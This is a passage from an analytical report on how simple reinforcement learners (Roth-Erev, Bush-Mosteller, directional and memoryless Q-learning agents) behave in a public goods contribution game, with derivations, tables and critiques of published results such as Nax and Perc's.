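| 10,000 | 3% | 46% |

Cooperation in the high-return group is falling toward zero, but so slowly that it takes about 300 million rounds to reach 40% and more than 10^19 to reach 25%. Someone watching the group for 10,000 rounds would probably report stable partial cooperation.

Lack of information explains only part of this. By the earlier estimate, an agent that averaged its payoffs could detect the cost of contributing at R = 0.9 after about 2,900 rounds. The Roth-Erev learner has hardly changed its behavior after three times as many. It measures an action's strength by the total payoff from that action, so an action can be strong because it pays well or merely because the agent has used it often.

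### Why contributing must die out eventually

In *On the Convergence of Reinforcement Learning*, Beggs (2005) proved that when all players use the basic rule, they eventually abandon every dominated action. Contributing is dominated in the dilemma range, so p goes to zero in both versions of the data store. Hopkins and Posch proved a related result, that in games generally the rule has zero probability of settling on a combination of actions that is not a Nash equilibrium. Their proof requires positive, bounded payoffs and starting strengths above zero for every action. The data store meets these conditions, since its lowest payoff is 0.3 in one version and 0.9 in the other.

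The core of their argument is that the learner never stops trying the better action. No payoff in the high-return store exceeds 9.1, so total strength grows at most linearly, and the probability of free-riding in round t cannot fall faster than in proportion to 1/t. The sum of 1/t over all rounds is infinite, so even an agent with a long run of luck as a contributor will free-ride infinitely often. Once free-riding has built up enough strength, its higher average payoff outweighs the noise.

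The requirement that payoffs be positive is easy to violate. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) defines the public goods payoff without an endowment, as R times the sum of contributions, minus the player's own contribution. A lone contributor then gets R − 1, which is negative in a dilemma, and repeated losses can push a strength below zero, where the choice probabilities are no longer valid. Adding a constant to all payoffs prevents this but slows learning, because the constant raises m. With 5 added to every payoff in the low-return store, the initial exponent drops from 0.35 to 0.10, although the incentives are unchanged. Multiplying all payoffs by a constant does not change the exponent.

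The expected motion also links learning to evolution. In the replicator dynamics of evolutionary biology, a type's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its success minus the population average. *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics* (Börgers and Sarin, 1997) derives the same equation from individual learning, as the continuous-time limit of a rule that Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller introduced in the 1950s. Roth-Erev learners follow a variant due to John Maynard Smith, which divides the growth rate by the average payoff and so puts the m in the exponent.

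### Bush-Mosteller learning and the risk of lock-in

A Bush-Mosteller learner has no strengths and adjusts its probabilities directly. In the version that Börgers and Sarin studied, payoffs lie between 0 and 1. When the learner earns u, it moves p a fraction u of the way to 1 if it contributed, or to 0 if it free-rode. The expected change in p is −p(1 − p)(1 − R), with R measured on the rescaled payoffs, so the direction is the same as for a Roth-Erev learner. But the change isn't divided by Q, so the steps don't get smaller with experience.

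*Reinforcement Learning and the Power Law of Practice* (Ianni, 2002) points out that a learner whose steps don't shrink can lock into any action in the long run, including a bad one, while the shrinking steps of Roth-Erev learners keep them close to an equilibrium in dominant strategies from some point on. In the data store example, if all payoffs are divided by 10, an agent whose steps don't shrink might earn about 0.5 per round whatever it does. If it starts at p = 0.5 and keeps contributing, p rises to 0.75, then 0.875, and so on. The probability that it contributes in every round forever is 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.875 × …, or about 29%. For a Roth-Erev learner with strengths of 5 and 5 and a payoff of 5 per round, the probability of contributing in each of the first T rounds is 1/(T + 1), which goes to zero as T grows.

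Replicator dynamics describe the average motion of both rules, so they cannot be used to detect this difference. Hopkins and Posch discuss a third rule with the same problem. This rule, due to the economist Brian Arthur, rescales all strengths each round so that their total grows by a fixed amount C. In a two-player game with payoffs of 1 and 2 and a dominant action for each player, agents using this rule can get stuck on the dominated action if C is below 1. A developer who rescales strengths just to keep the numbers manageable could therefore make it possible for agents to contribute permanently, and might credit the agents with cooperation that the rescaling produced.

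### Early luck

Under the basic rule, contributing eventually dies out whatever the learner's luck, but for a long time an observer mostly sees the effects of luck. Ianni describes the learner as an urn of coloured balls, one colour per action. The learner draws a ball at random, takes the matching action, puts the ball back and adds more balls of the same colour in proportion to the payoff. If both actions started with a strength of 5 and every payoff were 5, every number of contributions from 0 to 100 would be equally likely after 100 rounds.

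The high-return data store comes close to this case, because free-riding earns only 0.1 more than contributing. Agents that start out identical should therefore develop very different habits, with roughly one in ten contributing more than 90% of the time and one in ten less than 10%. An observer could mistake them for committed cooperators and free-riders. The average contribution rate of ten such agents has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, more than twice the expected decline of 4 points over 10,000 rounds, so we can learn almost nothing about the trend from a single trial run. Larger starting strengths reduce the spread. With a starting strength of 50 for each action, the standard deviation of an agent's long-run contribution rate falls from 29 points to 11.

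The spread also makes the group's average fall more slowly than in the table above, which assumes all ten agents have the same p. The factor p(1 − p) is small near 0 and 1, so agents with a strong habit of contributing or not contributing barely change.

### Forgetting and experimentation

In *Predicting How People Play Games*, Erev and Roth (1998) examined experiments of at least 100 rounds on games whose only equilibrium is in mixed strategies. They found that even a one-parameter version of the rule predicted behaviour better than equilibrium theory. Adding forgetting and experimentation improved the predictions. In a public goods game, these two additions have opposite effects.

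With forgetting, the learner multiplies all its strengths by 1 − φ each round. Roth and Erev used φ = 0.001. This scaling doesn't immediately change the probabilities, but it stops the total strength from growing once it reaches m/φ, where m is the mean payoff. With a mean payoff of 5, that limit is about 5,000. From then on, each new payoff has the same weight, and the odds of contributing fall at a steady rate per round instead of more and more slowly.

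With experimentation, the learner credits a share ε of each payoff to the actions it did not take and the remaining 1 − ε to the one it chose. Contributing then never dies out, because every successful round of free-riding also slightly strengthens the tendency to contribute.

| Version of the rule | Rounds | R = 0.3 | R = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 100,000 | 0.6% | 44% |
| Forgetting, φ = 0.001 | 10,000 | under 0.1% | 41% |
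| Forgetting, φ = 0.001 | 100,000 | under 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Experimentation, ε = 0.05 | Long run | 8% | 45% |
| Experimentation, ε = 0.2 | Long run | 36% | 49% |

These figures come from the expected motion for ten identical agents. In the high-return store, a group with ε = 0.05 settles permanently at about the level that a group using the basic rule passes through after 10,000 rounds or more. At that point, nobody could tell the two groups apart from their contributions, although only the first will stay there. In the low-return store, the permanent 36% at ε = 0.2 is a by-product of how the rule spreads credit, though it could be mistaken for a modest success for cooperation.

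Forgetting also means that an agent that happens to contribute for long enough may never try free-riding again. The strength of an unused action shrinks exponentially, so the chances of choosing it in each future round no longer add up to infinity, and the proof that the learner keeps trying free-riding fails. Roth and Erev prevented this by combining forgetting with experimentation. They accepted a similar risk in another version of the model, which sets any probability below 1% to zero, and noted that an inferior action may then survive while better ones disappear.

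### People learn differently

The prediction for the high-return store depends on the large payoffs that the other agents provide whatever the learner does, which act like a constant added to the payoffs of both actions. Erev, Bereby-Meyer and Roth (1999), in *The effect of adding a constant to all payoffs*, examined whether such constants also slow people's learning. They used an extended rule that reinforces an action by its payoff minus a reference point, which starts at zero and moves 1 or 2% of the way towards each new payoff. For a task with payoffs of 100 and 104, even this rule predicts nearly random choices after 500 rounds, which they considered implausible.

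Erev and colleagues ran a milder test with 28 students, who guessed 500 times which of two colours would appear. One colour appeared 70% of the time. One group earned 6 points for a correct guess and 2 for a wrong one, while the other lost 2 points for a correct guess and 6 for a wrong one. The extended rule predicted much slower learning in the group with gains, but the two groups did not differ significantly. In earlier experiments, changing the payoffs from 0 and 4 to −2 and 2 did speed up learning, and both new groups chose the likelier colour less often than people with payoffs of −2 and 2. Erev and colleagues concluded that adding a small constant can have a large effect when all payoffs are close to zero, but that increasing it further, which moves all payoffs away from zero, has little effect.

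The black-box experiments with computer partners allow a rough check in public goods games. Suppose a Roth-Erev learner chooses between contributing everything and contributing nothing, and its starting strengths add up to two rounds of payoffs.

| Game | Rule, 16 rounds | People, 16 rounds | Rule, 40 rounds | People, 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 players, R = 0.8 | 44% | 47% | 41% | 31% |
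| 12 players, R = 0.4 | 39% | 49% | 35% | 27% |

The rule correctly predicts that contributions end up lower in the twelve-player game. But it predicts that contributions fall early and then level off, whereas people's contributions were above the prediction after 16 rounds and well below it after 40. The comparison is loose, partly because people could contribute intermediate amounts. It still suggests that the basic rule underestimates how much people learn in the long run when R is high. Software agents that run the rule will learn as slowly as the formula implies.

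### Simulations of related learners

Roth and Erev simulated a two-player public goods game called "best shot", in which the larger of the two contributions determines how much of the good both players get. Player 1 chooses first, and player 2 responds. In equilibrium, player 1 gives nothing and earns $3.70, while player 2 provides four units and earns $0.42. In runs of 1,000 rounds from random starting strengths, player 1 nearly always learned quickly to give nothing, because free-riding makes a large difference to its payoff. Player 2 moved more slowly towards providing the good. Roth and Erev concluded that a model's predictions for the intermediate term, when the learning curve begins to flatten, can matter more than its limit. In the extreme case of the high-return data store, the limit is irrelevant to any real deployment.

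Giving agents the option to stay out can replace the decline with cycles. In *Learning to play public good games*, Bladon and Galla (2011) studied groups of three to five learners who could contribute, free-ride or stay out for a small guaranteed payoff. Contributions were multiplied by 1.8 and shared among the participants. Contributing is no longer dominated, because a lone contributor gets back 1.8 units for each unit put in if everyone else stays out. With three players who lost 0.1% of their past scores at each update, play spiralled in to a steady mixture. When they lost 0.01%, play kept cycling from contributing to free-riding to staying out and back. These results are for a version without randomness, and Bladon and Galla showed that noise can produce cycles even where that version settles down.

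Their learners also credit the actions they did not take with what those actions would have earned, so they need more information than a completely uncoupled rule allows. This extra information makes a large difference to how fast they learn. In the data store without an exit option, such an agent credits free-riding with exactly 1 − R more than contributing in every round. Its choice probabilities depend on the difference between the two scores, multiplied by a sensitivity β. If it forgets a fraction λ of each score per round, its probability of contributing settles at 1/(1 + e^(β(1 − R)/λ)). With β = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, that is 27% at R = 0.9 and 0.1% at R = 0.3, and the agent gets close to these levels within a few hundred rounds. Forgetting keeps this agent's contributions above zero, whereas under the Roth-Erev rule it makes contributions decline faster.

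*Learning leads to bounded rationality and the evolution of cognitive bias* (Leimar and McNamara, 2019) uses actor-critic learners, which see only their own payoffs but avoid the problem of large constants in another way. The "critic" is a running estimate of the learner's average payoff. The "actor" is a target contribution, around which actual contributions vary randomly. The target moves towards the contribution just made if the payoff beats the estimate, and away from it if the payoff falls short. Applied to the data store, this rule lowers the target each round by an average of the actor's learning rate times 1 − R. At the paper's learning rate of 0.002, the target would take about 360 rounds to fall from half to zero at R = 0.3, and about 2,500 at R = 0.9, where it would also wander randomly a good deal.

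In their own game, benefits level off and costs rise as contributions grow, so a selfish player does best by contributing something. They simulated 24,000 individuals in groups of two or three, each with a quality of 0 or 1 that set their cost of contributing. Learning brought contributions close to the Nash equilibrium of a single round, so the contributions that lasted were self-interested. By their payoff formulas, two partners of quality 0 end up contributing 0.5 each, although the pair's total payoff would be highest at 1.0 each.

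In a further simulation, Leimar and McNamara let individuals inherit a bias in how costly contributing seemed to them. When one partner contributes less, the other gradually learns to contribute more. This happens too slowly for the first partner to learn the connection with its own behaviour, but natural selection can still favour a bias towards contributing less. In pairs, individuals evolved to underestimate their own quality by 0.49 on average, close to the predicted 0.50, and so to overestimate the cost of contributing. For two partners of quality 0.5, a bias of that size cuts contributions from 0.75 to about 0.5, when 1.17 would be best for the pair. The bias shrank towards zero in larger groups, where each individual has less effect on the others. A developer who repeatedly adjusts agents' reward functions and keeps the version whose agent earns the most could produce the same bias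 against contributing in small groups.

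## Predicting what directional learners will do

A Roth-Erev learner adds up everything an action has ever earned, so its behavior changes more slowly over time. A directional learner compares only the last two rounds, so its learning never slows down, but it cannot average out the luck in those rounds. In the data store, directional learners respond quickly but are often wrong, and how much they keep contributing depends on details of the learning rule that a developer might think unimportant.

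### From hindsight to trial and error

Selten and Stoecker (1986) introduced the idea in *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*. They had 35 students play 25 ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against changing opponents. Experienced players cooperated until shortly before the end and then defected. In the model, each player plans a round in which to start defecting. The player may move that round one earlier if the last opponent defected first or in the same round, and one later if the player defected first. Players moved it in a direction that the model excludes in only 21 of 585 cases.

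The average intended round gradually moved earlier, from 9.2 in the thirteenth game to 7.4 in the last. The model implies that cooperation eventually disappears in a finite group, but Selten and Stoecker suspected that small errors might keep it at a stable level. The same issue arises in the public goods game.

Their players saw what the opponent did, so the rule is uncoupled but not completely uncoupled. Selten's later "learning direction theory" keeps this feature. *Taming Selten's horse with impulse response* (Neugebauer, Sadrieh and Selten, 2025) describes it as moving towards what would have been the best reply, like an archer who misses to the right and then aims further left. In a public goods dilemma the best reply is always to contribute nothing, so a player who learned this way could only lower their contribution.

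The learner that Nax and Perc study can observe whether its payoff rose or fell after it changed its action, but not which action would have been best. It attributes the rise or fall to its own change, as win-continue, lose-reverse rules also do. The rule is completely uncoupled, meaning that it uses no information about other players' actions or payoffs. It can therefore make mistakes when other players' actions caused the payoff to change.

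The evidence that people follow this rule is mixed. Participants in the black-box experiments showed only a weak tendency to follow it. *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior* found that a directional model fitted public goods data worse than all four alternatives. The predictions below are most reliable for software that runs the rule.

### The Nax and Perc model

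Each agent contributes its whole endowment with probability p, which lies on a grid with spacing δ, the step size. After each round, the agent compares its action and payoff with those from the previous round.

| Change in the agent's action | Payoff rose | Payoff fell | Payoff unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started contributing | p goes up by δ | p goes down by δ | Random step |
| Stopped contributing | p goes down by δ | p goes up by δ | Random step |
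| No change | Random step | Random step | Random step |

Nax and Perc call the three kinds of adjustment upward, downward and neutral. A neutral adjustment is the random step in the table, in which p stays the same, rises by δ or falls by δ, each with probability one third. Under the table's rules, an agent whose p has reached 0 or 1 takes no random steps, so a group in which every p is 0 would free-ride forever without some further disturbance. Nax and Perc add a small probability ε that an agent ignores the table for a round and takes a random step, which can move its p away from 0 or 1.

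Nax and Perc conclude that substantial cooperation can arise from what they call "(mis)learning", without any social preferences. They support this with a proposition and simulations.

According to the proposition, when R is below 1, the long-run average of p is below one half. It rises with the step size and with ε, and it approaches zero as ε does. When R is 1 or more, the average is above one half and approaches 1 as the perturbations vanish.

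The simulations cover a range of returns and step sizes at ε = 0.1. With small steps, the group ends up close to the Nash equilibrium whatever the return. With larger steps, the group mixes contributing and free-riding on both sides of R = 1, and contributions rise with R in the dilemma range.

### How a chance group reinforces itself

Suppose nobody in the low-return data store (R = 0.3) has been contributing, so every agent earns 1.0. Four agents then happen to contribute in the same round, and each receives 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. Because their payoffs rose when they started contributing, all four raise their p. Any one of them would have earned 1.9 by not contributing, but it can't learn this from its log.

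If all four stop in the next round, their payoffs drop from 1.2 back to 1.0, so they raise p again. The agents therefore learn to contribute both when they start together and when they stop together. An agent that contributes alone learns not to contribute, because its payoff falls to 0.3 when it starts and recovers to 1.0 when it stops.

The smallest group that can reinforce itself follows directly from the payoffs. If m agents start contributing when nobody else does, each of them earns R × m instead of 1, so they all gain when

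m > 1/R

This requires four agents at R = 0.3 and two at R = 0.9. The threshold depends only on R, so adding agents to the store creates more possible groups but doesn't change the threshold.

If all ten agents have p = 0.1, at least four contribute in 1.3% of rounds and one to three contribute in 64%. The low-return store needs four contributors for an attempt to succeed, so after a round in which no one contributes, about fifty attempts fail for every one that succeeds. In the high-return store two contributors are enough, and at least two contribute in 26% of rounds, while only one does in 39%.

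### The strength of the free-riding equilibrium

Nax and Perc express the same threshold through what they call a k-strong equilibrium. *Coordination Games on Graphs* (Apt, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2015) gives the usual definition, in which no group of k or fewer players can change their actions together so that every member is better off. With k = 1, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. When k equals the number of players, no group of any size can do this.

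Nax and Perc's wording is stricter than the usual definition, since it rules out a joint change that benefits even one member. Taken literally, it would make universal free-riding no more than 1-strong at any positive R, because if one player in a pair began contributing, the other would gain. They evidently mean the usual definition, because they treat free-riding as fully strong when R is below 1/n.

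Under that definition, the largest k for which universal free-riding is k-strong is 1/R, which equals n divided by the growth factor r, rounded down. Their chart for 16 players instead shows a straight line, k = 17 − r.

| Growth factor r | R | Largest k from the payoffs | Largest k on the chart | Smallest group that gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.125 | 8 | 15 | 9 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 4 | 13 | 5 |
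| 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 1 | 5 | 2 |

The line and the inequality agree only at r = 1 and r = 16. In between, the line is a valid upper bound but far too high. At r = 8, three players who contribute together earn 1.5 each instead of 1.0, so free-riding cannot be 9-strong. The error works against Nax and Perc's own argument by making self-reinforcing groups look much rarer than they are.

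### The average push

The example of a chance group starts when nobody else is contributing, so the others can only raise an agent's payoff. In most rounds, some of the others are already contributing, and they may stop just as the agent starts. To predict the group's behaviour, we have to average over all of these cases.

Let D be the net change in the number of other contributors from one round to the next. An agent that starts contributing changes its payoff by R × D − (1 − R), so its payoff rises only if

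D > (1 − R)/R

The right-hand side equals 1/R − 1, so this is the group threshold again, with the agent counted as a member. When an agent stops contributing, its payoff falls and p goes up only if D is below −(1 − R)/R.

If the others' habits are steady, D is distributed symmetrically around zero, so +3 is as likely as −3. Large changes among the others then raise and lower p equally often, and their effects cancel out. In the remaining switches, the others change so little that the agent's own loss decides the result, and p always falls. On average, each switch therefore lowers p by a number of steps equal to the probability that D lies within (1 − R)/R of zero. (Where that limit is a whole number, ties need separate treatment.) With ten agents at p = 0.5, the earlier calculation showed that the others' changes mislead an agent in 12% of switches at R = 0.3 and 41% at R = 0.9. All other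 switches lower p.

| Ten agents, all with p = 0.5 | R = 0.3 | R = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Net push per switch, in steps | −0.76 | −0.19 |
| Average change in p per round at δ = 0.1 | −0.038 | −0.009 |

So mutual reinforcement slows the decline without reversing it. With symmetric changes, the average push is downward at every R below 1, and it gets stronger as contributions become rarer because the other agents then create less noise. At p = 0.1, the push is −0.95 per switch in the low-return store and −0.33 in the high-return one. Nax and Perc write that once enough individuals make the same "wrong choice", the whole subpopulation is likely to adopt it, at least part of the time. That describes some episodes, but not the average change.

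The push weakens as the number of agents grows. With 100 agents at p = 0.5 and the same returns, it is only about −0.28 at R = 0.3 and −0.06 at R = 0.9. Population size should therefore make a considerable quantitative difference, though Nax and Perc may well be right when they report that it makes no qualitative difference to the outcome.

The calculation fails if agents tend to switch in the same rounds. Suppose all ten agents start or stop contributing together in response to the same signal, such as a nightly spike in load. In the low-return store, their payoffs rise from 1.0 to 3.0 when they start and fall back when they stop, and both changes raise p. Directional learners with a common trigger can therefore learn to contribute heavily, but they would unlearn this if someone staggered their schedules.

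The rule uses only the sign of a payoff change, and D is a whole number. For every R between 0.5 and 1, starting to contribute raises an agent's payoff exactly when D is at least 1. A group of these learners therefore behaves identically at R = 0.51 and R = 0.99, although an agent's own contribution lowers its payoff about fifty times as much at 0.51. Contributions should rise with R in a few jumps, at values such as one quarter, one third and one half, and stay flat in between. If agents can contribute intermediate amounts, the jumps will be more gradual.

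### Random drift

The push acts only in rounds when an agent switches, which is half of all rounds at p = 0.5 and 18% at p = 0.1. In the other rounds, the agent takes a random step unrelated to payoffs.

With δ = 0.1, an agent at p = 0.5 is five steps from either end of the scale, and random movement alone would take it that far in about 30 rounds. At R = 0.3, the push from payoffs would take it to p = 0 in about 13 rounds, so its direction depends mostly on payoffs. At R = 0.9, the push would take more than 50 rounds, so the agent usually reaches one end by chance first.

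Much of what looks like persistent cooperation is therefore not learned. If the payoffs never changed, every adjustment would be neutral, and the agents would contribute half the time on average without having learned anything. In a dilemma, the payoffs push a directional learner's contributions down from that 50%, but only weakly.

Smaller steps favour the push because its speed is proportional to δ, while the variance of the random steps depends on δ². This explains why the simulated groups came close to the Nash equilibrium when the steps were small. However, they approach it slowly as δ shrinks, because when p is small, push and drift balance at a value of p roughly proportional to the square root of δ. If the agents in the low-return store can never quite reach p = 0, they should contribute about 4% of the time at δ = 0.01 and about 1% at δ = 0.001.

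### The limit result and the simulations disagree

According to the proposition, contributions tend to zero as the perturbations vanish. But in the earlier simulations at R = 0.7, which used δ = 0.1, the final level hardly depended on ε, and Nax and Perc describe a discontinuous jump to complete free-riding when ε is exactly zero. If contributions tend to zero as ε does, there is no such jump, so the two statements cannot both hold for the same process.

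The proof compares how many perturbations it takes to move an agent from p = 1 to p = 0 and back. Moving down takes one, because after the first step the payoffs favour free-riding. Nax and Perc argue that moving up takes at least k, because a smaller group would lose by contributing. By their own definition it should be k + 1, since a group of k cannot gain. When ε is small, several perturbations coincide far less often than one occurs alone, so the group spends nearly all its time free-riding.

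This argument leaves out the neutral steps. Once a single perturbation raises an agent from 0 to δ, random steps can take it to 1 without further perturbations or help from others. Both transitions then require one perturbation, so making perturbations rarer slows them equally.

When δ = 0.5, p can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so this case can be worked out exactly. If perturbations are so rare that only one agent moves at a time, a disturbed free-rider ends up as a contributor 1 time in 25, and a disturbed contributor ends up as a free-rider 4 times in 5. Contributors are therefore one twentieth as common as free-riders, and the average contribution tends to 1/21, or about 5%, at every R below 1.

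So the limit is not zero, but this gap in the proof doesn't explain the simulations either. At δ = 0.1, an agent needs a long run of luck to drift from one end to the other, and the same kind of calculation gives a limit well below 1%.

A more likely explanation is that the range of p is ambiguous. Nax and Perc first define p as lying between δ and 1 − δ, but their adjustment rules and their proof let it reach 0 and 1. If agents can stay at 0, they do so until a perturbation moves them, so contributions nearly disappear when there are almost no perturbations. If p cannot fall below δ, an agent that starts at 0 and leaves can never return. It keeps taking random steps whatever ε is, and the group's contributions settle at a level that hardly depends on ε, although ε does affect how long this takes. The simulations show this second pattern, including the jump at ε = 0.

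For the data store the difference is large. A rough calculation with δ = 0.1, which treats successive rounds as independent, gives these long-run contribution rates:

| Range of p | R = 0.3 | R = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0.1 and 0.9, almost any ε | 17% | 35% |
| Between 0 and 1, ε = 0.1 | 2% | 4% |

In the first row, the lower limit alone guarantees 10%. Developers often stop probabilities from reaching zero to keep agents exploring. This could raise contributions several times over, and a developer could mistake the increase for cooperation.

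### Noise without chance groups

Economists had already explained contributions above zero, and their rise with R, by noise alone. In *Noisy Directional Learning and the Logit Equilibrium*, Anderson, Goeree and Holt (2004) modeled players who continuously adjust their contributions in the direction that raises their expected payoff, at a speed proportional to the gain, but are also subject to random shocks. Because contributions cannot fall below zero, shocks at that limit push them up on balance.

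In the long run, the probability density of a contribution x is proportional to e^((expected payoff of x)/μ), where μ measures the noise. In the linear public goods game, the expected payoff falls by 1 − R per unit contributed, so the density is proportional to e^(−(1 − R)x/μ). Anderson and colleagues show that the process always converges to this distribution. *A theoretical analysis of altruism and decision error in public goods games*, by the same three economists, had derived the exponential form in 1998 and predicted that contributions increase with the value of the public good.

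With μ = 0.2, chosen here for illustration, the average contribution is 25% of the endowment at R = 0.3, 34% at R = 0.6 and 46% at R = 0.9. Contributions rise with R because each mistake reduces a player's payoff by less, so players make more mistakes. This does not require any group to form by chance.

Nax and Perc present their group mechanism as a complement to this explanation, because players who know nothing about the game cannot weigh the cost of an error. Their point about information is fair, since players in the 2004 model respond to expected payoffs, which cannot be worked out from a log of two rounds. The two explanations can be tested against each other, though. If the cost of errors drives contributions, contributions should rise between R = 0.6 and R = 0.9. Directional learners that contribute either everything or nothing should contribute the same amount at both returns.

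The claim that contributions can persist without social preferences still holds, but in a weaker form than "mislearning" suggests. Payoffs push directional learners towards free-riding on average, but randomness keeps them from free-riding completely. A group whose contributions start at 50% will contribute less over time, then level off where randomness balances the push from payoffs. This also resolves an apparent conflict with Nax (2015), since *Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games* attributes falling contributions to learning from payoffs.

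### Free-riding where contributing pays

When R is above 1, the same errors produce free-riding. An agent that starts contributing changes its payoff by (R − 1) + R × D, where D is the net change in the number of others contributing. If D is −1, the agent's payoff falls by 1 however large R is, which pushes the agent back towards not contributing.

With ten agents at p = 0.5 and R above 1, 41% of switches mislead agents against contributing, the same share that mislead them in favour of it at R = 0.9. The average push towards contributing is +0.19 steps per switch at both R = 1.1 and R = 5. With p confined between 0.1 and 0.9, the rough calculation gives long-run contributions of about 65%, compared with 35% at R = 0.9. Nax and Perc found the same thing in their simulations, where free-riding spread among agents that would all have done better by contributing. Some people in the high-return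 black-box experiments never learned to contribute fully, perhaps for a similar reason.

A larger step size δ therefore raises the group's total payoff in a dilemma (R < 1), because it keeps agents from learning to free-ride, but lowers the total when R > 1 and contributing is in each agent's own interest. A developer who increases δ because doing so raised contributions to the data store would make the agents worse at learning from payoffs in general. That setting would reduce their contributions if the return later rose above 1, or if the same agents took on a task where each gains more from its own effort than it puts in.

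## Predicting what Q-learning agents without memory will do

Two Q-learners paired together contribute most of the time when the return on contributions is high, because each one's learning distorts what the other can learn. They do this even though a Q-learner should be fairly good at detecting that free-riding earns slightly more. It gives recent payoffs a fixed weight, so its learning does not slow down with experience as a Roth-Erev learner's does, and it averages over more rounds than a directional learner.

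### The update and the choice of action

A Q-learner without memory keeps one estimate, Q, for each action. After taking an action and receiving a payoff r, it revises that action's estimate:

new Q = Q + α × (r + γ × highest estimate − Q)

After each round, the agent updates its estimate, Q, only for the action it took. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence. The discount factor γ sets how much the agent values later payoffs, so Q approximates the total discounted value of a stream of payoffs. With γ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 in every round forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

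Most researchers combine this update with an "ε-greedy" choice rule. The agent picks a random action with probability ε, the exploration rate, and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate.

Unlike learners that remember past play, a Q-learning agent without memory cannot act differently depending on whether its partner contributed or free-rode. It is still guaranteed to learn the best reply to a partner whose behaviour is fixed, but not to a partner that is also learning.

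### One cycle, round by round

Banchio and Mantegazza put two such agents into their free-rider game (where R = g/2) with ε = 0.1, α = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, and started both with estimates higher than anything the game could yield. The agents settled on joint free-riding only when the return was low. At high returns, contributing was still the higher-rated action for most of the last 20,000 of 100,000 rounds, with short spells of free-riding at irregular intervals.

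An example at R = 0.9 shows where these spells come from. With an endowment of one unit, each agent earns 1.8 if both contribute and 1.0 if neither does. If only one contributes, it earns 0.9 and the free-rider earns 1.9. If both contribute forever, the payoffs are worth 18 to each agent, compared with 10 if both free-ride forever. Suppose both agents' value estimates are near 17.6. Agent A has tried free-riding a few times while B contributed, and A's estimate of the value of free-riding has just overtaken its estimate for contributing.

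| | A's choice | B's choice | A's estimates afterwards (contribute, free-ride) | B's estimates afterwards (contribute, free-ride) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 17.60, 17.61 | 17.60, 17.58 |
| Round 1 | Free-rides | Contributes | 17.60, 17.62 | 17.56, 17.58 |
| Round 2 | Free-rides | Free-rides | 17.60, 17.58 | 17.56, 17.54 |
| Round 3 | Contributes | Contributes | 17.60, 17.58 | 17.56, 17.54 |

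In round 1, A earns 1.9 and B earns 0.9, which pulls B's estimate of contributing below its estimate of free-riding. In round 2, both free-ride and earn 1.0, so both lower their estimates of free-riding. A has not contributed in either round, so its estimate of contributing still reflects earlier rounds in which B also contributed, and is now higher than its estimate of free-riding. Both agents go back to contributing in round 3, and the cycle can start again once further experiments make free-riding look better.

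A's estimate of the payoff from contributing is out of date in round 2, when contributing alone would have earned it only 0.9. A would learn this only by contributing while B was free-riding. At 10% exploration, A contributes in only one in twenty of the rounds in which it prefers to free-ride, and the spells of joint free-riding are short. The agents explore independently, but their estimates move together because each one's payoff depends on what both do. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling.

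B stopped contributing in round 2 because its payoff had dropped. It was not retaliating, since it has no record of what A did, and it would have reacted the same way to a drop caused by a faulty server. Patience does not give the agents a reason to contribute, because the discounted term in the update is the same whichever action they take. Banchio and Mantegazza note that an outside observer could not distinguish the result from a cartel whose members cannot observe each other well and sometimes punish one another.

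Coupling can also arise when there are more than two actions. In another of their simulations, two advertisers choose which of three search keywords to bid on, and bidding on all three is the dominant strategy. In more than half of the 50 runs, both advertisers ended up bidding on all three. But in 18 runs, each learned not to bid on the other's best keyword, which raises their expected payoffs from 0.3 to 0.6 per round.

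### How much exploration ends the cooperation

To find out when cycles can last, Banchio and Mantegazza replaced the random updates with their averages, as if the agents played very often and learned very little each time. They also assumed that both agents start with identical estimates, which then stay identical. Under these conditions, joint free-riding is always a resting point. Their Proposition 1 establishes that a second, cooperative resting point exists only if

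ε < 1 − √((2 − g)/g)

which in terms of R is 1 − √((1 − R)/R). At this point each agent rates the two actions equally and divides its time between them, which is the smoothed version of the cycles. Which resting point the pair reaches depends on its starting estimates. (One sentence in the paper's discussion has the condition the wrong way round, but the proof confirms this version.)

| g | R | Cooperation possible if exploration is below | Share of time contributing is preferred, at ε = 0.1 |
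|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 18% | 86% |
| 1.4 | 0.7 | 35% | 95% |
| 1.6 | 0.8 | 50% | 98% |
| 1.8 | 0.9 | 67% | 99% |

The last column follows from their formula for the cooperative resting point. At 10% exploration, this point exists for every R above about 0.55, which covers nearly the whole dilemma range for a pair.

More exploration reduces cooperation because an agent that often tries contributing during joint free-riding soon learns how low the payoff is. When R is higher, contributing loses less, so agents must explore more to detect the loss. Randomness therefore lowers contributions among Q-learners, although it sustains them among directional learners. Two Q-learners at R = 0.9 should contribute in about 94% of rounds when the exploration rate ε is 0.1. At ε = 0.7, they should prefer free-riding and contribute only through random exploration, in 35% of rounds.

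Real agents experiment at different times, so their estimates never stay identical. When Banchio and Mantegazza allowed different starting estimates, the averaged equations became chaotic, so two runs that started almost identically soon followed unrelated paths. The pair in their example still spent over 90% of the time in a small region where each agent rated its two actions about equally. Cycles therefore seem to persist without the symmetry assumption, although the proposition no longer guarantees them.

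### Agents that learn about both actions equally fast

The cycles depend on agents learning about the two actions at different speeds. While both agents prefer contributing at ε = 0.1, each updates its estimate of contributing in 95% of rounds and its estimate of free-riding in 5%. These figures are reversed when both prefer free-riding. Banchio and Mantegazza proved that, for any Prisoner's Dilemma and a broad class of learning rules that extends beyond Q-learning, a cooperative resting point exists at some unequal learning speeds, again assuming identical starting estimates.

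Their Theorem 3 covers the opposite case, where an agent updates all its estimates at the same rate. Such an agent learns the dominant action, however many opponents it has and whichever learning rules they use. The result does not require symmetry.

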